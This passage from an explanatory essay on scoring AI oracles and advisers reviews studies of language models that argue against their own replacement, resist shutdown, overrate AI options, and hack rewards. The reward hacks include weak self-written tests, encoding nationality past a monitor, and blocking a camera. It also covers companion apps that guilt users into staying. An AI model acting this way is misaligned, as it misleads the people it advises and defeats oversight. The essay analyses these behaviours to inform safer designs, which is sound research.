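Migliarini and colleagues use "self" to mean whatever identity the prompt gives the model, and they say that their measure doesn't reveal motives. They still interpret some results as signs of a deep-seated tendency. For example, when they told Qwen3-30B Instruct to willingly accept replacement if a superior model emerged, its self-preservation rate fell from 76.6 to 32.1 percent, and they took the remaining 32.1 percent as evidence of an objective that competes with instructions. But the model was also following an instruction to be the old system or the new one, and 32.1 percent is not far above what guessing would produce. In the reasoning version of the same model, the instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate to 3.2 percent.

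Every role in the prompts is an AI system, but a human role would have helped to distinguish self-preservation from advocacy for any assigned role. The bias would look like advocacy if a model told that it was a bookkeeper argued just as strongly to keep the bookkeeper's job, while the case for self-preservation would be stronger if the model defended only AI systems.

A similar objection applies to reports of models resisting shutdown, including the Palisade experiment with OpenAI's o3. The models may have been trying to reconcile two conflicting instructions, one to finish a task and one to allow the shutdown.

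Role-play would still matter in practice, because companies routinely begin a prompt by telling the model that it is their own assistant, much as the researchers did. A council that set up its AI adviser this way and then asked it whether to replace it could get slanted advice, whatever the cause. A simple precaution, modelled on the neutral role, is to ask in a fresh conversation that describes both systems as third parties.

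### Successors, security flaws and real products

Migliarini and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the replacement. When they described it as a fine-tuned version of the old system, meaning the same model with some further training, the self-preservation rate fell by 8.7 points in Qwen3-30B Instruct, 16.5 points in its reasoning version and 18.3 points in gpt-oss-20b. When they said instead that they were asking a competing model the same question, the rate rose by about five points in all three models.

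They conclude that models resist a break in identity, and resist less when the successor is a continuation of themselves. A more mundane explanation is that a fine-tuned version of a system should be easier to install than an unfamiliar one, which removes the main excuse for refusing the upgrade. The reasoning version's rate also varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 14.9 points) that its 16.5-point drop is weak evidence by itself.

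In a harder test, the two systems were equally capable but the deployed one was a known security risk. One description said that 8.7 percent of the code it produced contained recognised weaknesses. The researchers tried this on six models and report that the bias persisted. It did, but not evenly:

| Model | Ordinary scenarios | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 76.6% | 78.4% |
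| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 33.1% | 46.0% |

Three of the models defended themselves clearly less often, and only one did so clearly more often. The result for Qwen3-30B Instruct is still worrying, because it defended itself no less often when keeping the old system meant accepting unsafe code.

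The last test comes closest to a model judging its own future. The researchers replaced the invented scores with published ones and addressed each model by its real name. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the deployed system, it accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, although Claude had a stronger profile than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 accepted GPT-5.2 in 68 percent of trials and other companies' models less often. Its stated reasons included "ecosystem compatibility".

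Some of this difference may be sensible, because moving to a newer product from the same supplier usually causes less disruption. But it also looks like loyalty to a manufacturer, which would matter commercially if it were real. Migliarini and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the difference comes from knowledge of product families or from deliberate tuning. The figures also cover only each model's answers as the deployed system, so they don't show whether the same model would have dismissed compatibility if it had been the proposed replacement.

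Claude Sonnet 4.5 again erred in the opposite direction. It accepted replacement by almost every challenger, including some with lower published scores, in 51 to 100 percent of trials. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have overcorrected. A model that always accepted replacement would have a self-preservation rate of zero but still give bad advice about upgrades.

### AI as a default recommendation

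Far more people ask an AI what to study or where to invest than ask it whether to replace it. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested how often models recommend AI in response to such questions. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 prompts that didn't mention AI and asked for the five best options in investment, study, careers and start-ups.

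AI or machine learning appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. It was in almost every list about study or start-ups, 61 percent of those about careers and 41 percent of those about investment. Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI *should* appear in such a list. All their prompts asked for the best or most promising current options, and they cite other research in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

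To look for bias, the researchers asked the models for numbers that could be checked. One test used official US pay records for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched by occupation, state, industry and several other details. The models overestimated pay by an average of 11.0 percent for the AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the others. The researchers then took 495 matched pairs and swapped only the job titles. The models' estimates for the same job were about 10 percent higher with the AI title, whereas AI jobs in the records paid only 2.7 percent more.

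The salary comparison may overstate the models' error, because the records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for a type of job in an area, and companies may pay AI specialists well above it. In another test, which doesn't depend on wages, the models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications university programmes had awarded. They overestimated by 28 percent more for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes, with a plausible range of 13 to 46 percent. All 11 models erred in the same direction in both tests.

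Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data and system prompts that identify models as AI assistants, but they did not test any of them. The first seems the most likely, because a model trained on recent public writing would have been exposed to a lot of optimism about AI's future. The bias also does little to keep a model in use, since a student who follows the advice and takes a degree in machine learning need not use the model again.

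The pay experiment is still relevant to Armstrong's claim because it shows that a label can change a forecast. If the words "AI engineer" can add 10 percent to a salary estimate, the words "consult the AI" might raise a plan's estimated chance of success, though Trabelsi and colleagues did not test this. Even a small increase could matter, because the AI in the water-mains example did harm by slightly overrating its own accuracy.

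### Favoured products and familiar prose

Programmers often ask a model for code that needs an outside service, for example to turn speech into text, and the model has to pick one. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) examined more than half a million such answers from seven models released by 2024. In 15 scenarios, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a suitable service. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured Google in eight of them, while most of the other models favoured Amazon.

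The Gemini result is more likely to come from example code that the models all learned from than from a tendency to promote their makers. DeepSeek's model, from a Chinese company with no stake in Google, used Google's service in 98.6 percent of its answers about speech recognition. OpenAI's models rarely chose Microsoft, even though Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

Zhang and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they compared the models' choices with market shares. Market share explained only part of the pattern. Microsoft had 23 percent of the cloud market but appeared in only 2 percent of the code the models wrote for cloud hosting. The researchers leave open whether the rest comes from how companies select data, how they train the models, or deliberate promotion.

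Sometimes a model replaced a service that the programmer had already chosen. When one of the researchers asked Gemini to fix a bug in a program that used a free tool for processing speech, it rewrote the program to use a paid Google service. The seven models made such replacements in only 2.0 percent of the answers that involved existing code, but people may well miss them, since 87 percent of participants in a related test did not notice the change. Telling the models to keep the original service made replacements much less common but did not eliminate them.

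Models also appear to favour the way other models write. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website. They then asked a model to choose between two offers of the same product, one with the original human description and one with the machine's. GPT-4 chose the offer with GPT-4's description 88 percent of the time. Human research assistants, who did not know which description was which, preferred GPT-4's 28 percent of the time.

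With summaries of scientific papers, the gap was much smaller. GPT-4 chose the paper with its own summary 77 percent of the time, and the human judges preferred GPT-4's version 60 percent of the time, so GPT-4's summaries may simply have been better. The group of human judges was small, and some of the models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, as GPT-4 did in about three quarters of the product choices. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to balance this out.

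Mixtral, a French company's model, chose the products with GPT-4's descriptions 95 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4 itself did. This suggests that the models favour a similar style of prose, rather than that each favours its own work. But the preference could still affect a council that asked an AI to compare its repair plan with the engineer's, since the AI's plan would have an advantage unrelated to how well it would fix the pipes.

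### Apps that delay a goodbye

All of these experiments concern what a model recommends. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with each of six popular apps and then said goodbye. In 37 percent of 1,200 such farewells, the app answered with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something it had not yet told them.

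In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was presumably low, because people usually write little after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

This is the only one of these studies in which a system's behaviour directly prolonged its own use. Training for engagement could explain the behaviour, since most of the apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases. But De Freitas and colleagues observed the apps' replies, not how the companies trained them. A developer might instead have written instructions to keep users talking, or the model might have been imitating a clingy character from fiction.

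Even if engagement does explain the replies, the effect would depend on the period over which a company measures it. Rewarding longer conversations would encourage replies that make users feel guilty for leaving, but rewarding a model for having the same customer next month might discourage them, because they would drive some users away for good. A planning assistant trained on return visits would therefore have little reason to plead with a council at the end of a meeting.

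### Ranking plans

None of these experiments tests Armstrong's claim. The researchers did not give a model two plans for the same job, one that relied on further advice from the model and one that didn't, and check whether it rated the first too highly. Nor did they replace the model in such a plan with an equally good adviser to see whether the rating changed. Trabelsi and colleagues cite work by Bo, Mok and Anderson that comes closer. It found inconsistent biases in whether models favour algorithms or human experts, though it looked at preferences between advisers rather than plans.

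## Can an oracle be scored so that further use gains it nothing?

Designers can score an oracle so that it gains nothing when people ask it again. Researchers have proposed several methods, which work fairly well for forecasts but less well for plans. A plan that uses the AI later may be better for that reason, and any score based on the plan's quality will then be higher.

### An answer that nobody reads

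In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described two designs meant to stop an oracle from manipulating its users. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward. They also assumed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, which would then collect the highest possible reward. Under ordinary scoring, such an oracle will always give such an answer.

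Switching the oracle off before anybody reads its answer would remove the incentive, but the oracle would then have no reason to give a useful answer either. The first design, the counterfactual oracle, pays the oracle only on rare occasions when nobody reads what it said. Suppose the council asks how much water its pipes will lose next month. The oracle gives a number. Usually it then shuts down with a reward of zero, and the council reads the number afterwards. But occasionally, say one time in a hundred, the system hides the number from everybody. An automatic process waits until the end of the month, reads the meters and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and write the reward as:

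```
R = I_E × S(F, o)
```

*F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *I_E* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the average value it expects. A common choice is minus the squared error. If the town is equally likely to lose 4 or 8 million litres, a forecast of 6 is always off by 2 and scores −4. A forecast of 8 is right half the time and off by 4 the other half, so it averages −8.

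The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, so it does best by giving E(*F* | *E*), the average value of *F* when nobody reads the answer. An unread answer cannot influence *F*, so the oracle cannot increase its reward by choosing words that would change *F*. An alarming forecast might well lead the council to ask more questions, but only if the council sees it, and then the reward is zero whatever happens next.

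This removes the incentive that effect scoring creates. It does much less about cumulative reward. In the earlier example, answer X was right less often than answer Y but brought *n* further questions worth 0.9 each. Suppose now that an erasure happens with probability ε and that the oracle's reward adds up over all the questions it receives:

```
score(Y) = 0.95ε
score(X) = 0.80ε + (1 − ε) × n × 0.9ε
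```

X brings further questions only when people read it, so the last term contains 1 − ε. Each of those questions earns a reward only if an erasure follows. But every term contains ε, so it cancels when the two scores are compared. With one erasure in a hundred, X scores higher once *n* exceeds about 0.168, compared with 0.167 without any erasures. The protection against cumulative reward therefore has to come from ending the count after each question, which Armstrong and O'Rourke require of both their designs.

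Erasures also leave the council without an answer, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against running the oracle again to get one. If the first oracle can foresee that the council will put the same question to a second one, it will forecast a world in which the council has read the second oracle's answer. This brings back the influence that the design was supposed to remove. A council that uses this design must therefore sometimes go without an answer, even when it badly needs one.

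### Forecasts that change what they forecast

To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast is published, investors and customers react to it, and each company earns 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned only from erasures, the cases in which nobody read the forecast. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not for published forecasts.

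Take the company that would earn 6 if nobody read anything about it. The trained oracle forecasts 6, and once that is public, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead would not have been right either, because the higher forecast would have pushed the profit up to 8.88. A forecast *o* comes true only if *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which gives 10.5. The same rule gives these results for other companies:

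| Profit if nobody reads a forecast | Profit once the oracle's forecast is public | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 15.6 | 21.0 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would forecast 10.5 and be right. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, which is too low by nearly a quarter. The first oracle would be more useful to an investor who wants to know what the company will earn. Making an oracle safe in this way therefore makes its forecasts less accurate whenever people react to them. The two oracles would agree about next month's rainfall, which a forecast can't affect.

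Only one forecast can come true for each of these companies, but in other situations several can. Suppose that residents fill their baths and buckets whenever the oracle forecasts that the taps will run dry on Saturday, and that doing so empties the reservoir. A forecast of dry taps then comes true, and so does a forecast of normal supply. Since both are accurate, an oracle rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer either. Under cumulative reward, it could favour the one that leads to more questions, and a council expecting a shortage will ask many. A counterfactual oracle forecasts a normal supply, because if nobody reads the forecast, nobody fills a bath and the taps keep running.

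### Why an unread plan is hard to score

If nobody reads a plan, nobody follows it. The pipes keep leaking whatever the hidden plan contained, so the automatic process has no basis for scoring a good plan above a bad one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognised a version of this problem. They noted that a counterfactual oracle can usefully predict a medical treatment's success only if someone actually tests the treatment when an erasure happens. The council could likewise test plans for its mains. Its staff would write the four plans themselves and ask the oracle for each plan's chance of success. After an erasure, the council would pick one of the four at random and carry it out without seeing the forecasts, and the result would determine the oracle's reward.

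Used like this, the oracle judges plans that other people wrote. A random choice among the four plans succeeds with probability 0.636, against 0.857 for the best of them, so one erasure in a hundred lowers the town's overall chance of success by only about 0.002. But the arrangement produces very little evidence, because a town that repaired ten mains a year would score one forecast every ten years.

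It also leaves Armstrong's ranking unchanged. If one of the plans is to ask the AI at every trench, the trial has to include those consultations, or the crew would not be following the plan. Accurate forecasts will still rank that plan first, and a council that reads them will choose it. The council will then keep consulting the oracle, even though the oracle gains nothing from that choice.

If the oracle also wrote the plans, something would have to carry out each hidden plan without people reading it, perhaps a simulator or an automatic valve controller. But the design is safe because a hidden answer affects nothing that the oracle's reward depends on. Once a machine follows the plan, that is no longer true, and the oracle gets the most reward by finding whatever output does best in the trial. In a simulator this amounts to plan-quality scoring, with the simulator's mistakes included, and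 in the real pipe network it makes the oracle an agent.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) offers a variant that does handle actions. The planner builds a model of a world that differs from the real one in some chosen respect, works out which action would score best there, and then performs that action in the real world. Holtman illustrates the changed model with a dice game in which the red die has a six on every face. The systems he designs with this method include an emergency stop button and a counterfactual oracle.

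The other world exists only in the model, so the planner can score a plan without anyone having to hide it or try it out. But the designer must choose carefully how that world differs from the real one, since a player who planned for a die that always shows six would bet badly with an ordinary die. For an AI that proposes plans, the obvious choice is a world in which nobody can consult the AI again, though this really restricts the plans.

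### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only give answers from a list that its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest message that might do harm and allow only shorter ones. An oracle that can only name a plan, for example, cannot also describe a flooded school. People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards, so this is still effect scoring, but with most of the possible effects removed.

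The design suits plans better than the counterfactual oracle does, because the council can carry out the chosen plan and see how well it works. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar case, in which an oracle picks the most promising project from a list of research proposals. Nobody can judge the choice without a comparison, so they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. A council with two similar districts could test repair plans the same way.

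But the length of an answer has little to do with whether it brings people back. Suppose the list consists of the four plans for the water mains, and the reward is 1 if all three repairs are right and 0 otherwise. The oracle earns the highest average reward by naming the plan to ask the AI each time, which takes only two bits. If the council strikes that plan from the list, the oracle recommends the contingency plan, and the town's chance of success falls by 0.128.

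Even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" can have this preference. The council might ask whether the crew can safely go ahead without checking again. If "no" leads to further consultations that raise the chance of success, effect scoring rewards "no". "No" may also be the honest answer, but the council can't tell whether it is from the word alone.

Repeated consultation also conflicts with one of the design's safety rules. Armstrong and O'Rourke require the designers to settle the reward for one answer before they ask the next question. Otherwise several answers, each harmless alone, could combine into a harmful message. In their example, designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers. Two answers can carry any of 1,024 messages. If the town cannot test the first repair until it has finished all three and turned the water back on, a plan to consult the oracle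 at each trench breaks the rule. With 32 possible repairs at each trench, the three answers could carry any of 32,768 messages before anyone had checked one of them.

The design is also weak when an answer helps to make itself true. If investors buy whichever share the oracle names, the oracle can turn an unlikely winner into a likely one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. Choosing a clamp for a cracked pipe meets this condition. A plan that relies on residents to save water might not, because they may cooperate only if they hear that a very intelligent machine has endorsed it.

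### Counting only the present answer

A designer who worries only about cumulative reward could make the system myopic and leave out the hidden answers and the lists. Answer X would then no longer beat answer Y.

Myopia does not lower the score of the plan to consult the AI at every trench. Under plan-quality scoring, the plan's 0.857 is a forecast, and the system earns it on the day it displays the plan. The later consultations raise the forecast but earn the system no further reward. Myopia limits which rewards the system counts, but the plan can still look far ahead, as any plan for next spring must.

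Myopia is a drawback in systems that work through a task step by step, since they have no reason to do groundwork whose benefits come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, proposed a way round this in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it, in cases where an early step looks harmless and sets up a later one.

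MONA trains the system on one step at a time and lets an overseer supply the foresight:

```
reward for a step = immediate reward
                  + overseer's estimate of how much the step
                    improves the prospects of the task
```

The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues use diagrams that Everitt and colleagues developed to prove that a system trained this way has a control incentive over its present situation, its present reward and the overseer's approval, but not over later situations or rewards. A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all of them.

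They tested this in three settings, and in each one they compared MONA with ordinary training on the same feedback.

In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, and then for a program that passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then a poor program that passed them. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set it had not written. The result held across ten training runs. The researchers had told the model to behave like a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement.

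In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and with suspicion when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's decisions became much worse, while the decisions of the model trained with MONA did not change. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

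The third was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, which doubled their reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

All three settings were small, and the researchers designed each to contain a hack, but they have the same structure as answer X. The model writes weak tests because they make the next reward easier to earn, much as a planning assistant might leave a job half done because the council would then return. MONA gives the first step no credit for reward earned in the second, so training encourages neither behaviour.

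MONA does nothing about effect scoring. The system still gains from anything that impresses the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent flattery or any other hack that fits into one step. This is a serious limit for an AI that proposes plans, because it hands over the entire plan in one step, and MONA offers no protection against anything in that step, including an instruction to come back. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make the steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A council might therefore ask for one stage of the plan at a time, but it would then be consulting the AI at every stage.

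### Who will finish the job?

Under MONA, the overseer rather than the system considers whether the system will stay in use. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways for an overseer to estimate how useful a step will be. In the safest, overseers imagine completing the task themselves and approve a step only if it would help them do so. In the next, they assume that the AI will continue the task.

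The difference decides whether Armstrong's preference survives. Suppose the crew has repaired the first main, and the AI can either hand over its table of symptoms and repairs for the other two or offer to answer questions at each trench:

| | Table | Offer to answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer assumes the AI carries on | 0.90² = 0.81 | 0.95² = 0.90 |
| Overseer assumes the town finishes alone | 0.90² = 0.81 | 0.85² = 0.72 |

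An overseer who expects the AI to stay will approve the offer of future help, while one who expects the town to finish alone will approve the table, because the engineer won't be able to take up the offer. The second overseer therefore rewards the AI for leaving people able to manage without it, though this lowers the chance of getting both repairs right by about 0.09.

Farquhar and colleagues think this stricter version is probably too conservative, since people can often evaluate a plan they could not carry out. They expect the other version to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it for their main experiments. That choice suits their aim of stopping hidden strategies, since an open offer of advice is not hidden. But MONA in its recommended form would still prefer plans that use the AI again.

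Either overseer also has to supply the numbers. If the overseer takes the figure of 0.95 from the AI and the true figure is 0.88, the offer is worth 0.77 and the table is the better choice. The overseer's approval would then repeat the AI's mistake. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could get help from a prediction market or a commissioned research team. This might produce a more accurate figure than 0.95, but traders betting on whether the mains will hold have no reason to care who maintains them.

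Reward hacking can return if the overseer sees how things turn out instead of having to guess. The researchers tried something close to this in the loan task, where they replaced the overseer's judgment with the decision a frozen model made after reading the rewritten application. The model being trained learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through its tone, even though its training was still myopic. For the council, approval based on what happened after the crew took the advice would be effect scoring again.

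MONA has drawbacks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. A system would be unlikely to learn such a move if an overseer had to see the point of each step. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, which they consider weak enough for people to notice and correct most reward hacking. They also caution that a model may still show the behaviour after the incentive is removed, because it may have learned it elsewhere in its training.

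### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most ambitious proposal would train an AI that has no preferences about the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of this design, called Scientist AI. The design's central component, the Predictor, estimates how probable a statement is given a fixed body of data, and keeps no memory between questions.

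Their main rule, which they call consequence-invariant training, is that training must never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor may learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for causing them. The rule also covers choices that designers make outside the training run, such as picking between saved versions according to how well they did after release. This matters because in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection between learners brought back an incentive that the reward had excluded. A company that followed the rule could not choose between versions of its planning assistant by how many customers came back.

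The training data would also differ from a language model's. A program would first label each piece of text as either an established fact or something somebody said. The claim that the Earth is flat would be recorded as something a particular society published in a particular year. The Predictor would then have to explain why people write such things, whereas a language model learns to write them. Bengio and colleagues hope this will keep the Predictor from picking up human drives, including the wish to survive. *AI Safety* (2026), which places Scientist AI within a larger system of checks, suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AIs.

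The models that argued for keeping whichever system the prompt told them they were may have been playing a part learned from human writing. If so, a Predictor trained to explain such writing should be less likely to play that part. Nobody has tested this, because nobody has yet built the full design. The labelling program exists only as a list of requirements.

### How a predictor might become an agent

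Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways the Predictor could still acquire goals. For example, a system that minimises its prediction error might try to make the world easier to predict, as some of Krueger and colleagues' learners did with their random numbers. They reply that the Predictor's data are fixed before training starts, so no change in the world can improve its score. Later observations can be used only as ordinary data in a later training run.

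The Predictor might also become goal-directed by accident. Here they offer a theorem about harms that would require many coordinated wrong answers, such as a long series of false assurances that something is safe. In simplified form:

```
chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor  ≤  C × R
```

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. To take invented figures, if one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small and that consequence-invariant training helps keep *C* down, but they do not measure either.

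Even if Bengio and colleagues are right, the theorem has little bearing on Armstrong's effect, because they leave honest, uncoordinated mistakes outside its scope. A Predictor could produce the effect without a coordinated scheme by repeating one modest error, overrating the AI's accuracy by 0.07 at each trench.

They also define mathematically what it means for a Predictor to be indifferent to consequences. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely beforehand and differ only by a relabelling, the Predictor must treat them alike. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the Predictor's forecast influences which way it goes. A Predictor that meets the definition cannot steer the marker to a point five steps right of the centre from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards the matching point on the left. It could still steer the marker to the centre,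 which is its own mirror image. A council that returns and a council that stays away are rarely equally likely, so the definition probably gives little direct protection against a pull towards further use, and that protection has to come from the ban on rewarding consequences.

The design handles self-fulfilling forecasts more satisfactorily. It treats publishing a forecast as an action with its own effects, and the Predictor can answer questions about that action. For the fictional company, a good Predictor could report that the profit will be 6 if nobody publishes a forecast and 7.8 if somebody publishes 6, and that 10.5 is the forecast that would come true. Where several forecasts would come true, as with the taps on Saturday, a separate program chooses between them by written rules. People can inspect and dispute those rules, whereas cumulative reward might have determined the choice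 out of sight.

Critics have questioned one of the main uses proposed for Scientist AI, as a guardrail that blocks harmful requests or actions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that such a filter cannot reliably stop every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. It also asks why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it guards. This is a good question about agents, but it is a weaker objection when the AI only gives advice, because a council that had such a Predictor could ask the Predictor its questions instead.

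*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a more basic doubt by arguing that an oracle that interacts with a lasting world is still an agent, whose actions are text, though it has less control than other agents. Bengio and colleagues would agree that the text has effects, but they claim that nothing in the training selects the text for those effects. That claim could be true even though people read the text.

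### From a predictor to a planner

The Predictor proposes nothing by itself. To get plans from it, someone has to build it into a program much like the one Karnofsky emailed to Tallinn in 2011, where it would supply a more trustworthy prediction step. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that such a program would be safe, and they note that it may be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

The program would still give top rank to the plan to ask the AI at every trench if that plan really had the best chance of success, but the size of its advantage could change. The Predictor has no incentive to overstate the adviser's accuracy, even when the adviser is the system it belongs to. If the records showed that the adviser was right only 88 times in 100, the contingency plan would rank first, and the council would avoid the mistake that the overconfident AI led it into.

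The Predictor's accuracy depends on its records. Bengio and colleagues claim accuracy only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and a new adviser has no past muddy photographs from this town's trenches to learn from. A well-calibrated Predictor should therefore give a wide range instead of a confident 0.95. But a program that ranks plans by their average forecast would discard the range, and the council would see only which plan came first.

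## What can be required of the plans themselves?

A council usually buys its AI already trained and has no say in how the developers scored it, but it can set conditions on the plans it will accept. The substitution test, the consultation charge and the handover rule below are inferences from the water-mains example, not published proposals, and no experiments support them yet. The remaining measures come from published work on oracles and on dividing labour among AI systems, most of which addresses other dangers.

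### Swapping the adviser

The substitution test checks whether a system rates a plan more highly because the plan uses that system. A tester takes the plan to ask the AI at every trench and rewrites it so that the crew asks someone else, who is just as accurate, quick and expensive. The system then rates each version in a fresh conversation:

```
favour towards itself = rating(plan using the system)
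                        − rating(plan using an equal adviser)
```

Under plan-quality scoring, the system should rate both versions the same, because the crew is right 95 times in 100 either way. Equal ratings would show only that good advice is useful. Under cumulative reward, the system gains nothing from questions people ask someone else, so it should rate the original version higher. The 2026 benchmark on replacing AI systems also used swaps, but it changed the role the prompt gave the model, whereas this test changes the adviser in the plan.

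The choice of substitute matters. These invented ratings show three systems that a tester would want to tell apart:

| Adviser in the plan | No favour | Favours itself | Favours AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Another company's AI | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| An engineer | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A tester who tried only another company's AI would wrongly clear the system in the last column.

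The test can also miss the mistake that caused the harm in the water-mains example. If both versions give the adviser's accuracy as 95 in 100, when the AI's true figure is 88, the system rates both the same and the error stays hidden. A better test leaves the figure out. The tester gives the system the same past photographs, diagnoses and results twice, labelled once as its own record and once as somebody else's, and the system has to work out the accuracy itself.

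Some differences have innocent explanations. By the second trench, the original adviser has seen the first one, unlike a newcomer. Under effect scoring, the system may predict that the crew will follow an engineer's advice more readily than a machine's. Small differences are also hard to measure. If ratings of the same plan typically vary by 0.1 from one run to the next, a tester needs about 400 runs of each version to detect a difference of 0.02 reliably. A developer or a testing institute could run that many, but a town council would not.

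### Charging for each consultation

The council could instead tell the system to subtract a penalty, *c*, from a plan's score each time the plan consults it. The plan to ask the AI at all three trenches then scores 0.857 − 3*c*, and the contingency plan still scores 0.729. The contingency plan scores higher once *c* exceeds about 0.043. If three sound repairs are worth £100,000 to the town, that threshold is about £4,300 per consultation.

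As the charge rises, the best plan in this example goes straight from three consultations to none. If the crew uses the table wherever it doesn't ask the AI, one consultation gives a 0.770 chance of success, two give 0.812 and three give 0.857. Each consultation adds slightly more than the one before, because a correct repair at one trench is wasted if the crew gets another wrong.

A flat penalty for each consultation can also discourage consultation where it helps most. Over ten trenches, asking the AI raises the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.60, but the break-even penalty falls to 0.025 per consultation. A penalty of 0.03 would let the AI recommend itself for the three-trench job but not for the ten-trench one.

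The charge makes sense if it stands for real harms that the score leaves out, such as streets staying closed while the crew waits, or the engineer losing skill. The council has to estimate those harms, and if it sets the charge far too high, it gives up 0.128 of its chance of success without any benefit. A charge that is too low doesn't correct an overconfident AI. When the AI is really right 88 times in 100, the table is better even with no charge, but the AI subtracts the charge from its own inflated forecast, so it can still rate consultation above the table.

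The system might also find plans that avoid the charge. For example, a plan could have the crew dig all three trenches before sending all the photographs in one message, which would count as one consultation but leave three streets dug up at once. A permanent connection to the pressure gauges might also count as one consultation. The council would do better to charge for each decision that depends on the AI than for each contact with it.

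None of this does much to counter the effect of cumulative reward. In the earlier example, answer X earned more than the better answer Y once X led to more than 0.167 further questions on average. Deducting 0.043 from the reward for each further question raises that threshold only to 0.175. To remove the incentive completely, the deduction would have to cancel the whole reward of 0.9, which amounts to making the system myopic.

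### Asking for a plan that works without the system

Under the handover rule, the council asks for the best plan on the assumption that nobody can consult the system afterwards:

```
score(p) = E(U | people follow p, and the system is unavailable from now on)
```
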